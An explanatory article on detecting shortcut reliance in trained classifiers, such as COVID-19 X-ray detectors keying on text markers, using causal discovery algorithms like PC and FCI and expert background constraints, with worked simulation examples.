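# Auditing shortcut reliance in trained models with causal discovery and expert constraints

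## What does it mean for a trained model to rely on a shortcut?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, such as chest X-rays with diagnoses or photographs of birds with species names, and then assigns labels to new cases. Training adjusts the program until its predictions match the labels. This process does not distinguish a sign of disease from a scribble in the corner of the X-ray, so the program can learn to base its predictions on any property that goes along with the label in the training data. Researchers call such a property a shortcut when people who know the task would reject it as a reason for the decision. A model that relies on a shortcut can score well on test data from the same source as its training data and fail on data from other sources.

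One way to check a trained model for shortcuts is causal discovery. The auditor builds a table that lists human-readable properties of each case, such as fluid around the lung or a text label on the film, alongside the model's prediction. An algorithm then infers from statistical patterns which columns influence which. Experts narrow the search by ruling out influences they know to be impossible.

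### Text markers in COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what their accuracy depended on. The 408 positive images in the training data came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the more than 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore separated positive from negative images perfectly. Janizek explained in an account published by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system can then "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

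The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish hospital system. Simpler networks did no better on these X-rays, and the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it. To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and the laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and it altered the lungs, the markers and the edges.

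The researchers then tested this directly by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplied the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, which divided them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score more than the markers did, and none lowered the positive image's score more. These figures come from one pair of images, so their direction matters more than their size.

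Testing at another hospital would not have caught every shortcut. Differences in how patients stood in front of the machine appeared in both the American and the Spanish data, so a network could rely on posture and still keep some of its accuracy when tested abroad.

Those networks are no longer current, and DeGrave thought their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" even then. Newer models have the same problem. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed a training method to reduce sensitivity to borders and text marks. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached small classifiers to the layers of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, and found patterns of confidence consistent with the use of chest drains as a shortcut.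 Language models have a similar problem. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant details to mathematics problems and measured a relative loss of accuracy of 17.6% across five open-weight reasoning models, all fairly small by current standards. They cut the loss to 2.5% by editing the models' weights.

Many remedies for shortcut reliance require the shortcut to be known already. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, got their best results by combining rebalanced training data with a method that separates the misleading feature from the useful ones inside the network. Both steps require someone to identify the misleading feature first.

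### Use and legitimacy

Calling text markers a shortcut involves two claims. The first is that the network used the markers, which an auditor can determine by swapping them. The second is that the markers are not a proper basis for diagnosing COVID-19, which is a medical judgement that no experiment on the network can settle.

Some notation helps to keep them apart. Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the prediction of the model under audit, and Z a human-readable feature of the case. A model *relies* on Z if changing Z in the input, while the rest of the input stays the same, changes the distribution of Ŷ. The idea behind this comes from the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation, which Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, applied to classifiers: one thing helps to explain another if intervening on the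 first changes the distribution of the second. In symbols, for some values a and b,

p(Ŷ | do(Z = a)) ≠ p(Ŷ | do(Z = b)).

The "do" means that somebody sets the feature to that value, as opposed to picking out the cases that happen to have it.

A *legitimate feature* is one that people with knowledge of the task accept as a proper basis for the decision. It does not have to cause the label. For example, a cough is good evidence of a cold but does not cause one. A *shortcut* is a feature that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data, but is not legitimate.

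*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a purely statistical definition of shortcut learning that needs no panel of experts. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning means relying on the spurious part. This definition is precise, but someone must still say where the model will be deployed. If posture is correlated with COVID-19 in every hospital where the model will be used, posture is not spurious by this definition, yet most radiologists would still object to the model relying on it.

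Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, make the same criticism of the whole field. No model can generalise to every possible distribution of data, and researchers rarely specify which ones they mean. Of the 287 papers Bell and Wang reviewed, 44% objected to spurious correlations because they fail to generalise, 36% because they are irrelevant to the task, 28% because they do harm and 18% because a human would not use them. Only 4% used a causal definition. Many papers gave more than one reason, and the reasons can conflict. DeGrave's example is a system that infers from an X-ray that the patient is old and raises the odds of disease accordingly. The association is real, but the system's output would mislead a doctor who expects a finding about the lungs.

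A model can also encode an attribute without relying on it, as *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) notes. For example, an investigator may be able to recover the make of the scanner from a network's internal activity even if the make does not affect the network's output. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends altering the suspect factor while keeping the clinical content fixed, and checking whether the predictions change.

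Use and legitimacy vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Legitimate basis for the decision | Not a legitimate basis |
|---|---|---|
| **The model uses it** | Cloudiness of the lungs in the COVID-19 detectors (DeGrave and colleagues) | Text markers in the same detectors, a shortcut (DeGrave and colleagues) |
| **The model does not appear to use it** | Most recorded bird traits other than wing, tail and throat features, in a bird classifier (Sani and colleagues) | The make of the X-ray machine, in detecting an enlarged heart with MedCLIP (Pedersen and colleagues) |

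The evidence behind the four cells is uneven. Only the text markers were tested in an experiment that changed the feature alone. The evidence for lung cloudiness is saliency maps and altered images, but the alterations changed other things as well. The evidence for the bird traits comes from a causal-discovery audit. For the X-ray machine, the only evidence is that Pedersen and colleagues saw no telltale pattern in the model's confidence, and nobody re-imaged the same patients on a different machine.

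### Why correlation with the prediction is not enough

Doctors insert a chest drain to treat pneumothorax, a leak of air that collapses the lung. Pedersen and colleagues recall an older network that detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The network may well have used the drains, but the gap in AUROC alone doesn't prove that it did.

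A network that responds only to the edge of the collapsed lung and ignores drains would still give high scores to patients with a collapsed lung. Many of these patients have drains, so "drain present" and Ŷ would be associated in the records, even though erasing the drain from the film would not change the score. The collapse causes both the drain and the high score. If the auditor has not recorded the collapse, it is a *latent common cause*, an unrecorded factor that influences two recorded variables and so makes them associated. Comparing accuracy between films with and without drains does not solve this problem, because the two groups of patients may differ in many other ways.

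Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images containing bars, circles and rectangles, with a response that they made depend only on vertical bars and circles, so the right answer was known. Circles also made rectangles more likely. By their formulas, about 54% of the images with a rectangle contain a circle, against 42% of those without. Among images with the same bars, the response is therefore more likely when a rectangle is present, even though rectangles have no effect on it. The team trained a network on the pixels and left circles off the list of recorded features. FCI, a causal discovery algorithm that allows for latent common causes, correctly attributed the link between rectangles and the network's predictions to something unrecorded.

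### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. A path is any route between two variables that follows arrows in either direction. A path is open if it carries association and blocked if it doesn't. An auditor can block an open path or open a blocked one by *conditioning on* a variable, which means comparing only cases that are alike in that variable.

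In a chain such as hospital → marker style → Ŷ, association passes from one end to the other. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks it, so among films with the same marker style, knowing the hospital no longer helps to predict Ŷ, provided the hospital has no other path to Ŷ.

A common cause behaves the same way. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon governs both the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides therefore predict brightness, although changing the tides would not change the brightness. The association disappears among nights with the same phase.

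A *collider* is a variable on which two arrows of a path meet, and it reverses the rule. The path is blocked until the auditor conditions on the collider, and then it opens. Take 400 X-rays in which text markers and effusion (fluid around the lung) occur independently, and a model that flags a film if it has either one:

| | Effusion | No effusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Marker** | 100 films, all flagged | 100 films, all flagged |
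| **No marker** | 100 films, all flagged | 100 films, none flagged |

Over all 400 films, half of those with a marker show effusion, and so do half of those without. Among the 300 flagged films, 100 of the 200 with a marker show effusion, as do all 100 without one. The two unrelated features now have a strong negative association, because a flagged film with no marker must have been flagged for some other reason. An auditor who studies only flagged cases will find associations like this. Conditioning on something that the collider influences also opens the path.

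Colliders also help an algorithm infer the direction of arrows, as Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. In the chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the common cause A ← B → C, A and C are associated, and conditioning on B removes the association. This pattern therefore can't distinguish the three structures, however much data there is. The collider A → B ← C produces the opposite pattern, in which A and C are independent but become associated after conditioning on B.

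### From data to graph

An algorithm detects such traces with *conditional independence tests*. Each test checks whether two variables are still associated when certain others are held fixed, and yields a p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the variables were independent. The auditor chooses a significance threshold, α, often 0.05. If the p-value falls below α, the test rejects independence and the algorithm keeps the link between the two variables for the time being. Otherwise the algorithm deletes it. A false rejection can leave a link that should not be there, and a missed association removes a real one. Tests can easily miss associations in small samples, so failing to detect one does not show that there is none.

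Inferring causes from independence requires two further assumptions. Under the *Markov condition*, each variable is independent of everything it does not influence, directly or indirectly, once its direct causes are held fixed. So if the graph blocks every path between two variables, they will be independent in the data. *Faithfulness* is the converse assumption that every independence in the data reflects a missing link in the graph, not effects that happen to cancel.

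Averin and colleagues give an example in which two effects cancel: X raises Y, which raises Z, but X also directly lowers Z by the same amount. X and Z then show no association in the data, even though X influences Z by both routes. In an audit, X might be a portable X-ray machine that adds a marker to the film and also blurs it. If the marker raises the model's score exactly as much as the blur lowers it, the machine and the score look unrelated, and the algorithm wrongly deletes the link between them.

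Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near-cancellation can arise without being planned and is enough to make a test miss an association. In Sani and colleagues' simulation, images with rectangles are more likely to contain circles, which make a response more likely. They are also more likely to contain horizontal bars, and therefore less likely to contain vertical bars, which also make a response more likely. Calculating from their formulas gives a response in 75.6% of images with a rectangle and 74.8% of images without one. A test on 5,000 images would usually miss this gap unless it also held the bars fixed.

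## How does causal discovery audit a model's predictions?

Sani and colleagues (first posted in 2020, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025) use conditional independence tests to separate the features that cause a model's predictions from those that are only correlated with them. The auditor needs the predictions but not the model's weights or code, so the method also works on proprietary models.

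### The procedure

An audit takes four steps:

1. Train a model in the usual way, or take one that somebody else has trained.
2. Run the model on a set of cases and make a table with one row per case. Each row holds the prediction Ŷ and the concept features Z, which are human-readable properties such as "effusion present" for an X-ray or "curved beak" for a photograph of a bird.
3. Run the causal discovery algorithm FCI on the table, under the rule that Ŷ causes none of the features.
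4. Read off the edges between the features and Ŷ in the graph that FCI returns.

The feature columns come from annotators or from documents such as radiology reports, whereas the model computes Ŷ from raw inputs such as pixels. An auditor could put the pixels in the table instead, but a single pixel rarely affects the prediction on its own. Sani and colleagues point out that changing one pixel in a photo's background has no effect on the predicted label, though replacing the whole background may change it.

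The rule in step 3 is safe because a classifier's output cannot change the image that the classifier has processed. A doctor may insert a chest drain because of a prediction, but the drain will appear only in later images. Auditors can also add stronger constraints, such as that no feature causes any other, or that some features come before others in time.

### Edges and verdicts

FCI returns a partial ancestral graph, or PAG, in which every edge has a mark at each end. An arrowhead next to a variable means that this variable does not cause the one at the other end. A tail, which is a plain line end, means that it does. A circle means that the data are compatible with both. The rule in step 3 puts an arrowhead next to Ŷ on every edge that reaches it, so the verdict on a feature depends on the mark at the feature's own end:

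| Edge | Meaning | Verdict on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z influences Ŷ | Cause of the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z does not influence Ŷ, but an unrecorded factor influences both | Associated through a latent common cause |
| Z o→ Ŷ | Z influences Ŷ, or an unrecorded factor influences both, or both are true | Possible cause |
| No edge | Z and Ŷ are independent, at least among cases that are alike in certain other recorded features | Irrelevant |

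A feature with the verdict "irrelevant" may still affect the prediction through another feature in the table. Suppose each hospital has its own style of text marker and the model responds to the marker. If the table includes both hospital and marker, FCI finds no edge between hospital and Ŷ, although moving a patient to another hospital could change the marker and therefore the prediction. The verdict is still right about reliance, because changing the hospital without changing the marker does not affect the prediction.

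A → edge can also represent an indirect effect through an unrecorded variable. Suppose the model responds only to chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. If the table has a column for the collapse but none for the drain, the edge collapse → Ŷ is correct, because the collapse leads to the drain and the drain affects the prediction. An auditor could easily mistake this edge for evidence that the model detects a collapsed lung, when it relies on the drain as a shortcut.

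### Assumptions

The method assumes that the data arise in a certain way, which Sani and colleagues write as four equations:

Y ~ P

Z*ᵢ = gᵢ(causes of Z*ᵢ, εᵢ)

Xⱼ = hⱼ(causes of Xⱼ, νⱼ)

Ŷ = f(X)

In a medical example, Y is whether the patient has the disease, and P is its distribution among patients. The disease influences the high-level features Z*, such as fluid around the lung, which may also influence one another. The features determine the pixels X, apart from noise, and the model f computes the prediction from the pixels. The noise terms ε and ν are independent. The columns Z in the auditor's table are the features in Z* that somebody recorded.

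The table omits the true label Y because the audit concerns the model, not the disease. But Y is a common cause of many features in the table, so even features the model ignores will often be associated with Ŷ.

These equations allow the auditor to treat Ŷ as a simpler function of high-level features, some of them unrecorded. This is only roughly true for a real neural network, and Sani and colleagues call the graph an "intentionally crude approximation" to the prediction process. They expect the audit to find no causes if the network's internal features are unrelated to the recorded ones.

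The audit is harder to interpret when a recorded variable only partly matches what the network responds to. Suppose a network responds to the amount of fluid around the lung, but the table records only whether there is any. Patients with the same entry can still have very different amounts of fluid, so other signs of severe illness will remain associated with the prediction among them, even if the network ignores those signs.

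The method also requires that no recorded feature fully determines another. If a table has one column for "marker present" and another for "marker absent", neither column varies among films with the same value in the other. A test that holds either column fixed therefore cannot find any association between the other and Ŷ, so the algorithm can delete both links to Ŷ even if the model relies heavily on the marker. Auditors have to merge or drop such columns before they start.

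Finally, the Markov condition and faithfulness must hold. If they do, FCI's output converges to the correct PAG as the number of cases grows. With a limited number of cases, some tests will give the wrong answer. Averin and colleagues regard the accuracy of the tests as the most fragile assumption in practice. This accuracy depends on the auditor's choice of test, threshold and sample size, whereas the Markov condition and faithfulness are properties of the process that produced the data.

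The auditor does not have to assume that the table contains every common cause. This is the main attraction of FCI, since people who choose a list of features can never be sure that they have thought of everything a network might respond to. Many other methods of explaining predictions do need this assumption. Sani and colleagues show how it can go wrong with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each feature adds over every order of adding them. In their example the prediction is

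Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂,

and the auditor has not recorded Z₃. The Shapley value of Z₁ then comes out as (z₁ − E[Z₁])(μ₀z₃ + μ₁), which is zero for any case in which Z₁ has its average value. With Z₃ in the table, the value for the same case is ½μ₀(E[Z₁]E[Z₃] − E[Z₁Z₃]). This is not zero if Z₁ and Z₃ are correlated, as they generally are when the disease influences both. The example is a narrow one, because the false zero appears only at the average, but it shows that a feature the model uses can seem to contribute nothing.

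### The simulated images

The simulation of bars, circles and rectangles is small enough to work through by hand. Sani and colleagues imagined a research subject who looks at a series of black-and-white images and either responds (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0). An image may contain a horizontal bar (H), a vertical bar (V), a circle (C) and a rectangle (R), in any combination, along with random noise in the pixels. The formulas are:

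U₁ ~ Uniform(0, 1), U₂ ~ Uniform(0, 1)

V ~ Bernoulli(1 − U₁)

H ~ Bernoulli(U₁)

C ~ Bernoulli(U₂)

R ~ Bernoulli(expit(0.75H + 0.5C))

Y ~ Bernoulli(expit(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C))

Bernoulli(p) is a coin toss that gives 1 with probability p, and expit(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The hidden number U₁ makes horizontal bars more likely and vertical bars less likely. As a result, vertical bars appear in a third of the images with a horizontal bar and two thirds of the images without one. U₂ affects only the circles, which appear in half of all images regardless of the bars. The last two formulas make rectangles depend on H and C, and the response on V and C.

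In this simulation the features cause the label, while in the medical example the label causes the features. This difference does not affect the audit, because Y is not in the table and a trained network computes Ŷ from the image alone.

The researchers trained a ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on their 5,000 images, starting from weights learned on the photograph collection ImageNet. The network was right on 81% of 2,000 new images.

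That is about as well as any classifier could do. The response is partly random, so the best strategy is to predict whichever outcome is more likely for the shapes in the image. V and C are independent and each is present half the time, so the four combinations are equally common:

| Shapes in the image | Chance of a response | Best prediction | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither V nor C | 37.8% | 0 | 62.2% |
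| C only | 77.7% | 1 | 77.7% |
| V only | 88.1% | 1 | 88.1% |
| Both V and C | 97.7% | 1 | 97.7% |

The ideal classifier therefore outputs 1 if the image contains a vertical bar or a circle, and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy is 81.4%, the average of the last column.

The match with the network's 81% is good evidence that the network used both vertical bars and circles. A classifier that ignored either one would be right on at most 75% of images, even if it used the other shapes, because it could do no better than always output 1. The derivations below assume that the network follows the ideal rule exactly: Ŷ = 1 if V = 1 or C = 1.

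### The PC algorithm

FCI extends PC, an older algorithm named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991. PC assumes no latent common causes. Averin and colleagues describe PC in two phases, one that finds the edges and one that gives them directions.

PC starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It tests each pair for independence with no other variables fixed, then with one fixed, then two, and so on. It chooses the fixed variables only from those that still share an edge with a member of the pair. As soon as it finds a pair independent, PC deletes the edge and stores the fixed variables as the pair's *separating set*.

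Suppose the table for the simulated images has columns for all four shapes and Ŷ, which makes ten edges. If every test gives the right answer, PC deletes five of them:

- H–C and V–C, with an empty separating set, because circles are independent of both kinds of bar
- V–R, with the separating set {H}
- H–Ŷ, with the separating set {V}
- R–Ŷ, with a separating set that contains C and one of the bars

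The edges H–V, H–R, C–R, V–Ŷ and C–Ŷ remain.

In the second phase, PC finds every three variables in a row whose outer two share no edge. If the middle variable is not in the outer pair's separating set, it must be a collider, and PC points both edges at it. The separating sets of H and C and of V and C are both empty, so PC orients H → R ← C and V → Ŷ ← C. PC then orients any remaining edge if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle. Neither condition applies to H–V, so it stays undirected.

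The conclusions about the predictions are all correct, since V and C cause Ŷ, while H and R do not. But PC makes one mistake about the features. It puts an undirected edge between H and V, which means that one influences the other, when in fact U₁ influences both.

In the original version of PC, the order of the columns could affect the result, because each deletion changed which variables the algorithm could hold fixed in the next test. Averin and colleagues credit the solution to Diego Colombo and Marloes Maathuis, who in 2014 proposed updating the list of these variables only after all tests of a given size are complete. Most software now offers this version.

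### Leaving out the circles

Sani and colleagues then left C out of the table to imitate experts who overlook an important feature. Of the six edges between the remaining four variables (H, V, R and Ŷ), two disappear.

H and Ŷ are associated before conditioning on any other variable. The ideal classifier outputs 1 for 67% of images with a horizontal bar and 83% of those without, because images with a horizontal bar less often have a vertical one. It always outputs 1 for images with a vertical bar. For the rest, it outputs 1 only if there is a circle, which half of them have whether or not they have a horizontal bar. H and Ŷ are therefore independent given V, so the algorithm deletes the edge between them and stores the separating set {V}. Sani and colleagues describe horizontal bars as independent of the response even without conditioning on V, but their formulas imply otherwise, since U₁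 makes H and V dependent.

V and R are also associated before conditioning on H, since rectangles appear in 62% of images with a vertical bar and 67% of those without one. Among images with the same value of H, only the circle affects whether a rectangle appears, and the circle is independent of V. V and R are therefore independent given H, so the algorithm deletes the edge between them, with {H} as the separating set.

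Conditioning on recorded variables cannot remove the other four associations. H and V share the cause U₁, H influences R, and V influences Ŷ. R and Ŷ share the cause C, which is no longer in the table.

The link between R and Ŷ also shows how a conditional independence test works in practice. For categorical data like these, the usual choice is the χ² test, which Sani and colleagues used in their audits of real image classifiers. It compares the number of cases in each cell of a table with the number that independence would predict:

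χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

About 2,500 of 5,000 images have no vertical bar. By the formulas, about 907 of these should have both a rectangle and a prediction of 1, compared with 841 if R and Ŷ were independent. Summed over all four combinations of R and Ŷ, χ² is about 32. Under independence, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test clearly rejects independence.

The association is much weaker when the test does not hold V fixed, because the opposing effects of circles and bars then largely cancel. Overall, the classifier outputs 1 for 76.0% of images with a rectangle and 73.2% of those without, and χ² is only about 4.7. PC and FCI both run this unconditional test first, and if it fails to reject independence, they delete the edge permanently. The conclusion about rectangles is therefore sensitive to the choice of α.

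If PC keeps the edge between R and Ŷ, its second phase gives that edge conflicting directions. The set {V} separates H from Ŷ and does not contain R, so PC must treat R as a collider in H–R–Ŷ and point the edge towards R. The set {H} separates V from R and does not contain Ŷ, so PC must also treat Ŷ as a collider in V–Ŷ–R and point the same edge towards Ŷ. If the auditor adds the rule that Ŷ causes no feature, only R → Ŷ remains, and the audit wrongly concludes that rectangles cause the prediction.

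### What FCI adds

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) begins like PC, by deleting edges and storing separating sets. But when some common causes are missing from the table, two unlinked variables may become independent only when the algorithm holds fixed a variable that shares an edge with neither. FCI therefore makes a longer list of candidates for each variable, called its Possible-D-SEP set, and runs another round of tests with them.

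FCI differs more from PC in how it orients the edges. Both ends of every edge begin as circles. When FCI finds a collider, it puts arrowheads next to the middle variable and leaves the far ends of the two edges unchanged. A later collider can add an arrowhead at the other end of one of these edges, producing a double-headed arrow, which PC cannot represent.

FCI then applies further rules to replace some of the remaining circles. One of these rules can show that a feature is definitely a cause of the prediction, Ŷ. Suppose a table of X-rays records the hospital, the year, the style of the text marker and Ŷ. Hospital and year are independent of each other, and both influence the marker style. Both are also associated with Ŷ, but not among X-rays with the same marker style.

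The marker is then a collider between hospital and year, so the edge from the hospital has an arrowhead at the marker. The marker also belongs to the set that separates the hospital from Ŷ, so it cannot be a collider on the path hospital–marker–Ŷ. The edge between the marker and Ŷ must therefore have a tail at the marker, which gives marker → Ŷ. An auditor who wants definite verdicts thus has a reason to record variables that influence the features, such as the hospital, even if nobody suspects that the model uses them directly.

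FCI makes weaker assumptions than PC, so its conclusions are less definite. If the table of simulated images includes the circles, PC returns V → Ŷ and C → Ŷ, but FCI returns only V o→ Ŷ and C o→ Ŷ, because it cannot rule out unmeasured common causes.

It also takes more computing time. According to Averin and colleagues, in the worst case the number of tests can grow faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Auditors can limit how many variables a test holds fixed, or use a variant called RFCI, which skips the longer lists of candidates and so may miss some independencies.

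Newer algorithms reduce testing by first searching for graphs that score well on fit to the data. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) compares several of them and finds that FCIT best balances precision and reliability. LV-Dumb, a simpler method in the same paper, is faster and often about as accurate, but it is a poor choice for an audit. It finds the best graph without latent variables and converts it into a PAG, which can therefore never contain a ↔ edge. The auditor would lose the only result that attributes an association to a latent common cause.

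### The finished graph

FCI can now complete the graph of the simulated images without circles. The extra round of tests deletes nothing, because no set of recorded variables separates any of the four remaining pairs. The collider in the row H–R–Ŷ puts arrowheads next to R on its edges with H and Ŷ. The collider in the row V–Ŷ–R puts arrowheads next to Ŷ on its edges with V and R. None of the further rules applies, so the graph is:

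V o–o H o→ R ↔ Ŷ ←o V

(V appears twice because the four variables form a ring.)

The edge R ↔ Ŷ is correct and gives the auditor a reason to look for the missing feature, although the graph does not show that this feature is circles. The graph also correctly has no edge from H to Ŷ. It marks V as a possible cause, which is correct but incomplete, because vertical bars do change the output.

The circle next to V remains because another explanation fits the data equally well. Suppose vertical bars influenced horizontal bars and had no effect on the network, while some unrecorded property of the images made both vertical bars and a prediction of 1 more likely. H and Ŷ would still be independent given V, V and R would still be independent given H, and the colliders at R and Ŷ would be the same. More images would therefore not help FCI distinguish this explanation from the true one. An auditor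 who could add a vertical bar to an image and run the network again could tell which explanation is true.

FCI would return the same graph without the rule that Ŷ causes no feature. The rule requires an arrowhead next to Ŷ on both V o→ Ŷ and R ↔ Ŷ, but FCI already places those arrowheads when it detects the collider at Ŷ. FCI can detect that collider only because the table includes horizontal bars, which separate V from R.

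## What do expert constraints add, and when do they assume the answer?

In the simulation of bars, circles and rectangles, the rule that Ŷ causes no feature did not change the graph, because the data already implied it. Auditors often know more than this rule, such as which columns describe earlier events or which features cannot influence one another, and an algorithm can use this knowledge to determine causal directions that the data leave open. But with other constraints, auditors assume what the audit is meant to test.

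### Kinds of constraint

| Constraint | What an expert might say about X-rays | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ŷ comes last | The prediction does not change the film | Arrowhead next to Ŷ on each of its edges |
| Tiers in time | The choice of hospital comes before the marker | Arrowhead next to the later variable on every edge between tiers |
| Forbidden link | The year has no direct influence on fluid around the lung | No arrow from year to fluid |
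| Required link | The hospital determines the style of marker | An edge that no test can delete |
| Ancestor statement | A collapsed lung leads to a chest drain, by whatever route | At least one directed path from collapse to drain |
| Cluster graph | Scanner settings and medical history both affect the film but not each other | Whole blocks of edges oriented or deleted |

Tiers are the most common form of expert constraint. Bang and Didelez (2025), in *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables*, assign every variable to a tier and forbid arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. The rule that Ŷ comes last is the simplest case, with all the features in one tier and Ŷ in the next. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) points out that tiers do not affect which variables share an edge. They also do not fully orient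 the edges. In FCI, a tier puts an arrowhead at the later variable but leaves the mark at the earlier one open, so a latent common cause remains possible.

Tiers also reduce the number of tests the algorithm has to run. If any set of recorded variables separates two variables, some set that excludes everything later than both also separates them, so the algorithm can leave those later variables out of its tests. In an audit, it therefore never has to hold Ŷ fixed when it tests whether two features are related. This avoids comparisons within the flagged films, where unrelated features such as markers and effusion can appear related.

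Forbidden and required links are more specific. Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*, distinguish between knowing that two variables are linked, knowing the direction of the link, and knowing that they are not linked. If a link is known to exist, an algorithm can skip every test of it. Pairs known to be unlinked must still be tested, because PC needs the separating set of each unlinked pair to identify colliders, and it finds that set by testing. Several popular programs mistakenly skip these tests.

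Schubert and colleagues show the error with the chain A → B → C and the true constraint that A and C share no link. Two of the programs, pcalg and causal-learn, skip the independence test for A and C, treat the separating set as empty and mark B as a collider, which reverses the arrow between B and C. A third program, Tetrad, does not orient colliders between pairs without a separating set. It gets the chain right but misses the collider when the true graph is A → B ← C. In most of the team's simulations, pcalg and causal-learn produced less accurate graphs as they were given more true knowledge, even when every independence test gave the right answer. The team's own version of PC waits to test the pairs that the expert says are unlinked until the other tests have removed links from the graph. If it then finds no separating set for a pair, it keeps the link even though the expert ruled it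 out.

An ancestor statement is about whether one variable causes another, either directly or through other variables. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Representation of Pairwise Causal Background Knowledge and Its Applications*, give the example of a chain in which smoking causes bronchitis, which causes dyspnea (shortness of breath). The data also fit the reversed chain, and a structure in which bronchitis causes both smoking and dyspnea. If experts know that smoking can cause dyspnea, only the original chain remains.

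Some ancestor statements can't be expressed as arrows. Suppose X can reach Y only through A or through B. The statement "X causes Y" implies that X directly causes A or B without specifying which, and no edge mark can express this. But Fang and colleagues note that arrows can exactly represent statements that one variable does *not* cause another, at least when there are no latent variables.

In *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery*, Ruiz de Vargas, Padh and Kilbertus (2025) let experts supply a cluster graph, which has arrows between groups of variables and specifies nothing inside them. An arrow from one group to another means that any direct influence between their members runs that way. If two groups have no arrow between them, the algorithm deletes every link between their members before it starts testing. A tier order cannot rule out links in this way.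 For example, if two groups of genes both regulate a third but have no links to each other, a tier order can only put one group before the other or both in the same tier.

### How one arrow settles others

A constraint on one edge can also determine the direction of other edges, because new colliders and cycles are not allowed. Suppose A and C each share an edge with B but not with each other, and B is in the set that separates them. If an expert adds an arrowhead at B on the edge between A and B, the other edge must be B → C. Christopher Meek published four such rules in 1995 for graphs without latent variables.

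The simulation shows how useful this can be. With circles missing from the table, FCI returned

V o–o H o→ R ↔ Ŷ ←o V,

in which vertical bars are only a possible cause of the prediction. The rival explanation was that vertical bars influence horizontal bars, while something unrecorded influences both the vertical bars and the prediction. Someone who knows how the images were made could rule this out by stating that vertical bars do not influence horizontal ones. That statement puts an arrowhead next to V on its edge with H. Since V separates H from Ŷ, V cannot be a collider, and V o→ Ŷ becomes V → Ŷ. The verdict changes from "possible cause" to "cause", although the expert has made no claim about the network.

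The rule excludes an unrecorded factor that influences both V and Ŷ. If there were one, V would be a collider between that factor and whatever produces V's association with H. Holding V fixed would then make H and Ŷ dependent, but in the data they are independent when V is held fixed.

The same thing can happen in an X-ray audit. Suppose the table contains only the hospital, the marker style and Ŷ, and the hospital is independent of Ŷ among films with the same marker. FCI cannot determine whether the marker affects the prediction. But marker style does not determine which hospital a patient attends, and once the auditor adds this fact as a constraint, the graph must contain marker → Ŷ. The constraint plays the same role as the "year" column in the earlier example.

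Rules for graphs with latent variables are harder to find. *Towards Complete Causal Explanation with Expert Knowledge* (Venkateswaran and Perković, 2024) gives an example with four variables in which 35 graphs fit the data equally well. An expert's statement that C does not cause B reduces the number to 13. All 13 also contain A → D and C → D, neither of which the expert mentioned. The existing rules could not derive A → D, so the paper adds new ones.

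The list of rules may still be incomplete. Venkateswaran and Perković proved it complete for certain classes of graph and found no failures in their simulations, but another group discovered a further rule while their paper was under review. An auditor can rely on arrowheads and tails if the constraints and tests are right, but a circle may remain even when the available information is enough to replace it with one or the other.

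### During the search or afterwards

An auditor can add expert constraints to the graph after the search or give them to the algorithm at the start. If every independence test is right, the two approaches should lead to the same conclusions. Bang and Didelez prove part of this for FCI with tiers by showing that the algorithm returns the same PAG as ordinary FCI if it uses the tiers only to skip tests. If it also uses them to orient edges, its conclusions are still correct, but it may leave some circles that it could have resolved.

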